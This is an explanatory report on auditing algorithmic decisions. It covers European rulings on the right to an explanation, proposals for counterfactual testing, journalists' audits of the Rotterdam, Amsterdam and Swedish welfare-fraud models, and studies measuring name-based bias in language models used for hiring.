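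The authority accepted that the supplier had to automate its decisions, because it receives 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month and checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. The supplier had still failed to explain its decision, as had KSV1870. But KSV1870's scoring was itself unlawful, because the company had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no statute to rely on. KSV1870 argued that it only provides a number and the supplier decides. The Court of Justice had already rejected that argument in 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, that a score counts as a decision if the outcome depends heavily on it.

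German courts have moved in a similar direction. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026), a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind one person's score of 85.96%. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) made it easier to show that a score influenced a decision. The court presumes that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless someone proves otherwise.

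Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can use the right, in a ruling of June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The case concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments, but had not established that this had happened. The Supreme Administrative Court held that Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete automated decision that had a legal or similarly serious effect on the person who asks. An auditor who recruits volunteers to request explanations would therefore need people whom the system has already turned down, and couldn't use the right to compare them with people who never applied.

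On the same day, PPC Land reports, the court held in another case that the general statistics a bureau feeds into its model are not personal data, even when the bureau selects them by a person's age and place of residence. The ordinary right to a copy of one's data doesn't cover them. The court was not asked whether an operator must disclose them as part of the "logic involved".

### From an explanation to a test

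All these rulings concern statements that the operator writes. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that such statements leave people unable to show that a decision was wrong, and proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation". The refused person, rather than the operator, would choose which inputs to change and see how the system responds.

If CK had been able to query D&B's system, she could have started by submitting her own data unchanged. A refusal would have contradicted the good rating in D&B's letter, and an approval would have contradicted the decision that lost her the contract. Either way, she would have found the discrepancy without needing an expert or a formula.

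Under Stewart's proposal, anyone whom an algorithm materially helped to turn down could request access within 30 days. The operator would have to provide the version of the model that made the decision, and if it hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in the applicant's favour. The applicant could send up to 50 altered applications and would get back a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each, but no code, weights or training data. A result would give grounds for appeal if a change

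- turned a refusal into an acceptance or the reverse,
- moved the applicant by more than 15 percentile points,
- moved an applicant near the cut-off by more than 5 points, or
- formed part of a pattern of at least three changes that fits a known kind of discrimination.

The operator would then have to justify the difference. Stewart chose 15 points to stay above random variation, estimated at 2 to 5 points in informal tests, and concedes that no peer-reviewed work supports that estimate.

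In Stewart's worked example, a hiring system scores Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Her score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. It rises to 0.58, still below the cut-off, when she instead changes her name from "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon". The first result may reflect age discrimination, or the system may have reacted to a career that now looks shorter. It may also have reacted to a contradiction, because her CV still mentions 25 years of experience, which a 2011 graduate could hardly have. The new name changes both sex and apparent ethnic origin, so Maria can't tell which of them mattered. She would need more queries to separate these effects. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to be irrelevant, and leaves the question to whoever hears the appeal.

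Fifty queries are more useful to an applicant than to an auditor, who wants to know whether an input such as sex changes the outcome for anybody. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, random testing could take hundreds of queries to find that out. Stewart expects trained testers from civil rights groups, unions or publicly funded services to do much of the testing, as they do in housing. They would have to pool results from many refused applicants, but an operator would watch for such pooling as a sign of abuse.

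### What 168 legal cases show

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, which run from 2012 to 2025 and come mostly from the United States. Stewart counted a case as successful if it ended in a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
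| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. That one case involved locked-out benefit claimants in California, and the state gave way to public anger and political pressure rather than evidence. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with access, those who received detailed reasons and those who received none both won 94% of the time. All four people who had detailed reasons but no access lost.

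These figures can't show that access causes claims to succeed, and Stewart doesn't claim they do. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and defendants often settle once damaging documents come out. Government agencies, which can compel evidence, had access in every resolved case they brought.

The coding adds to the problem. Stewart coded every case alone and repeated 50 of them after two weeks, which tests one person's consistency but not whether a second person would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. A plaintiff with a specific claim is more likely to win anyway, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case was.

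The group without access is also small, and its size is uncertain: the main table has 11 resolved cases, two other tables have 13, and the full list of cases has 14. The text describes three lawsuits as failures despite access, but the list classifies them as having had none. CK's case is listed as a success with full access, although according to the judgment D&B gave her nothing more after the 2019 decision. The gap between the groups is still large despite these problems, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

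Six cases against online platforms failed even though Stewart codes them as having full access. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, an American law that largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That explanation doesn't fit at least one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the US Supreme Court decided on the anti-terrorism statute without ruling on Section 230. Even so, a claimant can prove exactly what a system did and lose if no law prohibits it.

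### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also separates explanations for individuals from deeper access for authorities. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't let the person run the system.

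Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its developer used for training, validation and testing, if necessary through a remote connection. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have failed to settle the matter. They have to keep what they learn confidential. A newspaper or university gets no access under this article. (The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models.)

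Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments in force since 27 July move the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers credit scoring and hiring. Articles 74 and 86 are in a different chapter from those duties, so a refused applicant might argue that she can already invoke Article 86. That argument would be hard to win while the rules that define and govern high-risk systems do not yet apply.

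### Trade secrets and gaming

Operators have a reasonable case for secrecy. A credit bureau sells its scores, and a competitor who knew the formula could produce them without the years of work it took to develop. German law once protected this secrecy almost entirely. According to Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the data protection law of the time allowed the credit bureau SCHUFA to keep its formula, its weights and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

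The Court of Justice lets an authority or court examine the disputed information first. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, and the GDPR binds their staff to secrecy. This arrangement protects the operator from competitors without letting it alone decide what counts as secret. However, the applicant depends on an official with the time and skill to check a scoring model, or on a court that appoints an expert, as the Vienna court did.

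Stewart answers that people can test a model's behaviour without seeing its internals. Stewart calculates that 50 queries to a model with 10 to 50 inputs cover less than 1% of the possible applications. This should reassure the operator of a complicated model, but a few answers can reveal a linear scorecard. If the queries return exact scores, 50 well-chosen ones are enough to reconstruct a scorecard with 49 inputs. Scorecards that group entries into intervals take longer. An operator with a simple model could reasonably ask to return only "accepted" or "refused", which reveals much less per query but would also hide changes in the score that don't cross the cut-off.

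Operators also fear that applicants will learn which answers to give. Stewart replies that most applicants want a fair assessment of their real circumstances, and that American civil rights groups have tested landlords with paired applications since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. For fraud detection, where people have a reason to evade the system, only licensed representatives would get access. Stewart would also limit each person to ten queries a month across all applications, which appears to conflict with an allowance of 50 queries for each decision.

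The housing comparison is less helpful for preventing cheating by operators. A landlord doesn't know which applicant is a tester, but a company that runs a test interface knows every query on it is a test. It could make the interface ignore names and graduation years while the live system continued to use them. Stewart proposes that regulators send unannounced tests with unusual changes, require operators to log any difference between test and live processing, and punish operators that cheat as car makers are punished for cheating on emissions tests.

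## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: welfare-fraud models opened to outsiders

Journalists who investigated a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam obtained the model file and ran it on their own computers, so they didn't have to rely on a test interface run by the operator. They still had to trust that the city had sent the right file.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated those with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 people. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

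### How the reporters got the file

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023), which worked on the story with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to run its model, and that took nearly two years. It first released the model's training code, a list of inputs with their importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the WIRED article as republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city added the trained model later, when it faced possible court action.

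The city refused to release the training data, which covered 12,707 people it had investigated. Instead it sent a web page with charts showing how often each value of each input occurred. The reporters found that the code behind the charts contained the actual records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had sent them by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the reporters decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

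This accident helped the audit a lot. With only the charts, the reporters could have invented people and scored them, but they would have known little about which combinations of inputs occur in real life.

### Changing one characteristic for everyone

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. It had 315 inputs and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. The model added up the values from all the trees and scaled the total to give the score.

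Lighthouse Reports used the file to make two comparisons for each characteristic. For sex, they were:

group gap = average score of the women − average score of the men

controlled gap = average over everyone of [ *f*(person as a woman) − *f*(person as a man) ]

where *f* is the model. To calculate the second, the reporters made two copies of the records, set everyone in one copy to female and everyone in the other to male, and scored both. Each person therefore served as her own comparison, which testers who send paired applications to a system they can't see inside can only approximate.

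Women scored about 0.01 higher than men on average, but the gap in the controlled test was almost 0.02, so other differences between the sexes had partly hidden the effect. The gap was small, but it could move people near the cut-off into the top tenth of scores, which the city treated as high-risk. In the controlled test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group.

For parents the difference went the other way. Their share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the records. When the reporters changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor was 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

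Age affected the score more than any other single input. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The model had no input for ethnic origin, but about 20 inputs concerned language, which is a proxy for it. Setting all the measures of Dutch proficiency to poor made people 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as setting them all to good.

### Linked inputs and branching trees

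Changing one input can create a person who couldn't exist. One of Rotterdam's inputs recorded whether someone was a parent and another recorded the number of children, so changing only the first could produce a parent with no children. That person's score would mean little because the training data contained nobody like that. The reporters found more than 130 such links in the code and data and changed linked inputs together. They did the same for the city's districts, which the model stored as nine separate yes-or-no inputs. Their rules excluded impossible people but not all unlikely ones, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

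Decision trees cause another difficulty, because the answer to one question determines which question comes next. Suppose a tree adds 0.3 to a woman's score if she has children, but adds 0.3 to a man's score if he hasn't passed a Dutch test. If they were men, a mother who has passed the test would score 0.3 less, and a childless woman who hasn't passed would score 0.3 more. The average effect of sex on these two people is zero, even though it changes both scores.

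In the Rotterdam model, the effect of gender depended somewhat on whether a person had children. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 among people without children and by 0.018 among parents. To find larger interactions, the reporters had to change several inputs together. They couldn't try every combination of 315 inputs, so they based their profiles on the single-input results and on interviews with people the city had investigated.

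### From a typical man to Sara and Yusef

The reporters started with an artificial person who had the most common value for each input, as far as the linked inputs allowed. He was a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. They then changed him step by step into "Sara", a struggling single mother, and separately into "Yusef", an immigrant from Iraq. Rank 30,000 is the highest risk, and anyone above 27,000 is likely to be investigated. The published moves add up to these ranks:

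| Profile | Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical man | None | – | 16,815 |
| Sara | Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Sara | Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Sara | Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Sara | Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| Yusef | Speaks Arabic, not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| Yusef | Has flatmates, in a mostly migrant district | 5,245 | 25,456 |
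| Yusef | Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 |

Sara differs from the typical man in eight of the 315 inputs, and Yusef in five.

The ranks are less reliable than the scores. The reporters didn't have the city's real list, so they generated 30,000 random scores with the mean and standard deviation the city gave them, and ranked Sara and Yusef among these. The scores follow a bell curve, so the same rise in score passes more people near the middle than near the top. Being female moved Sara more than twice as many places as her money problems did, but when converted back into scores, the money problems had the larger effect, about 0.48 standard deviations against 0.41. The effect of each step also depends on the order of the steps, since each one starts from a different profile.

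The combined effects don't depend on the simulated list. When the reporters changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the high-risk threshold, over five times as many as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times and then suspended the model in 2021, well before the reporters published. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but wouldn't share details of the replacement it was developing.

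### What the file could not show

The reporters could show that the model gave women higher scores. But the city withheld the outcome of each past investigation, so they couldn't determine whether women broke the rules more often or compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men.

Even the outcomes would have needed careful interpretation, because the city had chosen people for the training data partly at random and partly through anonymous tips and checks on particular groups. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. If most of the women had come from tips and most of the men from random checks, the model would have learned to rate women as higher risk. Age was the most important input, yet only 52 people in the data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

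The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If that means it found violations 1.5 times as often, and random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, about two in three of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. The "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes.

A model file also cannot show what officials did with the scores. Rotterdam's algorithm only helped to choose whom to investigate, alongside random and themed checks. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote incorrectly that the city used it to deny tens of thousands of people benefits. What happened after someone was chosen depended on the investigators, who may have searched harder when they knew the person had a high score, or may have ignored the score. An auditor would need case files and interviews with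 staff to find out.

### Amsterdam's simpler model

In January 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam about Smart Check, a similar model that was still in development. The city complied immediately, but the reporters didn't publish their analysis until 2025. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and sent those scoring above 0.56 for investigation. It had only 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and the city had deliberately left out sex, age and nationality.

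Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a learned contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs, to produce a score. Staff could therefore see how much each entry added to a score, which is much harder with 500 decision trees.

The Rotterdam test would have found nothing wrong with this model, because nationality wasn't an input. To detect bias that works through proxies, an auditor has to compare real groups and real outcomes. Lighthouse Reports obtained such figures for the first version of the model:

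| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that reviewers thought 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones should be investigated. When these rates differ between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

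The city chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, adds that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

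The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. It gave less weight to cases that merited investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the nationality was Western. It did the reverse for cases that didn't merit investigation. After retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but a gap between parents and other applicants grew, which the city hadn't tested for.

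In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and caseworkers resumed the work.

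Lighthouse Reports found no clear explanation for the reversal, but chance may have contributed. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The pilot was large enough to justify stopping, but too small to measure the bias precisely.

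It is also unclear how staff worked with the model. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, describes three employees, one to check whether a flagged application merited investigation, one to investigate and one to decide. This was the plan, and it doesn't show how often the first employee overruled the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications in parallel. An auditor would have to settle this first, because the model and the staff can be compared directly only if both reviewed the same applications.

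Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual outcomes, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran on its own records. The reporters received only totals for each group and had to trust those numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

### What an auditor loses with poorer data

Reporters in Rotterdam had individual records without outcomes, while those in Amsterdam had totals with outcomes. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured how much such differences in data affect an audit. They simulated two public bodies, one predicting reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia and the other predicting which of 221,702 people in New York State had public health insurance. Both used gradient boosting, as Rotterdam did.

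The simulated operator trained its model on 70% of the records, and an auditor with complete data for the other 30% measured the gap between Black and white people. The insurance data grouped Native Americans with Black people. The researchers repeated this over 100 random splits to get a 95% range for the correct answer. They gave the auditor worse data and counted how often the new estimates fell inside that range. Because both models had small racial gaps, the researchers also created versions with large ones by reassigning most positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

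| What the auditor receives | Parole, large gap | Parole, small gap | Insurance, large gap | Insurance, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group totals with random noise (ε = 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of the records | 65% | 72% | 64% | 70% |
| Records without the least important input | 12% | 93% | 51% | 61% |
| Records without the six least important inputs | under 1% | 92% | under 1% | 5% |
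| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 86% | 95% | 49% | 61% |
| Synthetic records (CTGAN) | under 1% | 3% | under 1% | 6% |
| Synthetic records (PrivBayes) | under 1% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

The noise in the first row comes from differential privacy, which alters totals slightly so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. A smaller ε means more noise. Even at ε = 0.05, 63% to 99% of the estimates stayed in range when the totals came from the full sample, though small samples needed less noise.

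An estimate outside the range doesn't always mislead the auditor, because a large gap may still look large. But small samples can reverse the result. When the true gap in parole predictions was seven percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 suggested bias against the wrong group. Missing inputs matter when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records, and they tend to make large gaps look smaller. An auditor who doesn't have the full list of inputs may not notice that any are missing.

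An auditor who has records but neither the model nor its predictions can also train a copy of the model. Zaccour and colleagues found that this can work if the auditor has accurate information about the model's design, but training the copy uses up records. For the parole data, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records to get 90% of estimates in range.

Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones, did worst. One generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whether the true gap was small or large. The Rotterdam reporters had a milder version of this problem with a synthetic copy of their data. Women were more likely than men to be flagged in the real records, but slightly less likely in the synthetic ones. But when the reporters changed only the sex of each synthetic person, being female still clearly raised the score. That test requires plausible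 people and the real model, while comparing groups also requires a mix of people that matches the real data.

The noisy totals, which resemble what Amsterdam provided, look like the best result for privacy, but the simulation assumes that the operator counts honestly, and totals don't let an auditor explore why a gap exists. In a summary of the study, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the researchers recommend combining published totals with secure access to real records, including remote tools that let auditors run their own analyses.

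### Sweden's refusal

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency gave reporters neither a model nor totals. It used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those who claimed benefits while caring for a sick child. For three years it rejected almost every request, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. It once even told the reporters that figures it had already published in its annual reports were confidential.

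They eventually got data from the agency's supervisor, the Inspectorate for Social Security, which had examined the system for a 2018 report. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes records of 6,129 investigations from 2017, including their outcomes. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

Data from the random group showed, as the Rotterdam file could not, that women made no more mistakes in their applications than men. The model was still more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, it was 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men, and 2.4 times as likely to flag people with a foreign background as those with a Swedish one. As in Amsterdam, the result reversed on another measure, with the model's flags more often correct for people with a foreign background.

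Without the model or even a list of its inputs, the reporters couldn't tell what had caused these gaps. They also couldn't study women with a foreign background as a group, because the data came in five separate versions, each with only one characteristic.

The agency didn't dispute the analysis. It argued that selection was no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision, but Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* points out that payments can be delayed during an investigation. Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency stopped using the system during the inspection, saying it wanted to check whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. The authority closed the case that November because the system was no longer in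 use.

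## Hiring systems tested with paired applications

An auditor of a hiring system usually has neither the model file nor records of past applicants, but can often submit applications and see the results. This is enough for a paired test, in which the auditor sends the same system two applications that are alike except for a signal of sex, ethnic origin or age, such as a first name or a graduation year.

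Economists developed the paired-application method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that distinctively white names in that experiment brought 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

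Field experiments mainly show how employers behave on average, because a recruiter who saw the same CV under two names would remember it. If a program scores each application separately, an auditor can also test whether changing the name on a particular CV changes its score.

### Average gaps and individual flips

An auditor can summarise the results in two ways:

mean score gap = average over all pairs of (score under the first name − score under the second name)

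flip rate = number of pairs that get two different decisions / number of all pairs

Suppose a system invites everyone who scores 60 or more, and an auditor sends it four CVs, each under a man's name and a woman's name:

| CV | Score as Thomas | Score as Julia | Difference | Who gets an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager | 64 | 57 | +7 | Only Thomas |
| Nurse | 56 | 63 | −7 | Only Julia |
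| Accountant | 82 | 79 | +3 | Both |
| Driver | 41 | 44 | −3 | Neither |

The mean score gap is zero, and Thomas and Julia get two interviews each. But the flip rate is 50%, because changing the name changed the outcome for two of the four CVs. An auditor who reported only the average would clear a system that scores men higher for some jobs and women higher for others.

Real audits show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models the company, title, place and date of 6,006 real job postings, with four pairs of CVs for each. Within a pair, one CV had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The gap in acceptance rates depends on the difference between the two kinds of flip, and the flip rate on their sum, which can be calculated from the published counts:

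| Model | Gap (white minus Black), in points | Only the white name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured white names. GPT-5.4-mini had no statistically significant racial gap, but it changed its decision in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13% of applications, and in about six in ten of the pairs where it accepted at least one CV, it rejected the other.

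Race may not have caused all these flips. Gao and colleagues set the temperature (how much chance affects a model's choice of words) to zero and treated the answers as fixed. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that this setting doesn't make a model's answers fully repeatable. A model might also respond to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests. To measure both effects, an auditor can send the same application twice under one name, and again under two names from the same group. Only flips beyond the rate found in these comparisons are evidence about race, and Gao and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

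Flips may matter even more when one model's output feeds another. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million CV summaries, varying the candidate's name. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly with the name, mostly in extreme cases. When a model judged simulated candidates from these summaries, its judgments were unstable in both directions. The researchers warn that conventional fairness audits might miss this instability.

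### Audits that point in different directions

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias had reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names and men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers suggest that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then improved. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only one earlier model, and the experiment didn't test the cause.

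Vohra and Ravikiran found much smaller differences between groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They combined 12 profiles per field with 40 names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't reproduce that reversal in any of the three fields. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names raised the average rating by 0.047 points, and the difference in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points.

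To check whether they could have detected bias, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They recovered gaps of a quarter or half a standard deviation, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of a tenth or less, the size in dispute, from zero.

The two audits conflict less than their headline results suggest. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, was tested in both. Gao and colleagues found that it accepted applications with Black names 1.04 percentage points more often. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate for hiring ratings is in the same direction, but its margin of error just reaches zero. Gao and colleagues' test used 24,024 pairs, so it could detect a smaller effect than Vohra and Ravikiran's, which used 480 ratings.

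Vohra and Ravikiran also show that the design of a test can distort its result. In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of any demographic group, though the data can't establish which effect is larger. When four CVs differed only in the name, the models ranked them all equal, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties weren't evidence about race. The researchers had to mix CVs of different quality to get a usable ranking, and the models then described only 2% of requests as fairness tests.

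In one of the study's side experiments, reworded instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applications with Black names by 0.32 points. However, the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. The effect disappeared after the researchers gave every application the same share of names from each group.

### What realistic prompts brought out

Vohra and Ravikiran used short, bare instructions, while an employer's prompt may describe the company and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such details matter. They varied the names on real CVs, mostly from IT workers, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the difference in interview rates was close to zero.

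The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9%, and for Mistral Small 24B the gap rose from 2% to 11%. The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the decision, but it came back when they also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test they used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Where a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

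The models' written reasoning didn't help detect any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the demographic signal, and the reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Finding no disparity in a model tested without an employer's instructions is weak evidence about the employer's system. An auditor who can query only the underlying model therefore needs those instructions too.

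Karvonen and Marks also had white-box access to four open models, and used it to remove the bias. They ran each model on texts about people of different races, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction *u* that represents race. They did the same for sex. While the model judged a CV, they replaced each activation *v* with

*v′* = *v* − ( ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b* ) · *u*

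where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*, which has length one, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every activation ends up at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

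The same technique can help an auditor explain a result. In another experiment, the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An auditor with black-box access could see this gap but couldn't tell whether the models had inferred race or responded to something else about the colleges. When the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had derived from texts unrelated to these colleges, the gap shrank considerably. This is good evidence that the college was a proxy for race. The researchers couldn't run the same check on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because they didn't have access to those models' internals.

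### Checking one real decision at a time

These audits used test applications, so they can't tell a rejected applicant whether her own decision was biased. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for auditing the decisions of an applicant-tracking system, the software that employers use to collect, score and sort applications. The auditor first divides the inputs into qualifications, such as education and experience, and protected traits with their known proxies. For each applicant, the auditor then

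- sets the traits and proxies to the values of the favoured group and leaves the qualifications alone,
- has the system score the altered application, and
- flags the decision if the outcome changes.

The difference between the two scores,

Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*),

shows how many points the protected inputs added or took away. The method needs two queries per decision, or 20,000 for 10,000 applicants, and no access to the internals. Every flag comes with a concrete counterfactual, an altered application that anyone with access to the same system can submit again. In Barach's example, a woman scored 28.1 and the system rejected her. With the protected inputs neutralised she scored 66.3, which was enough to advance.

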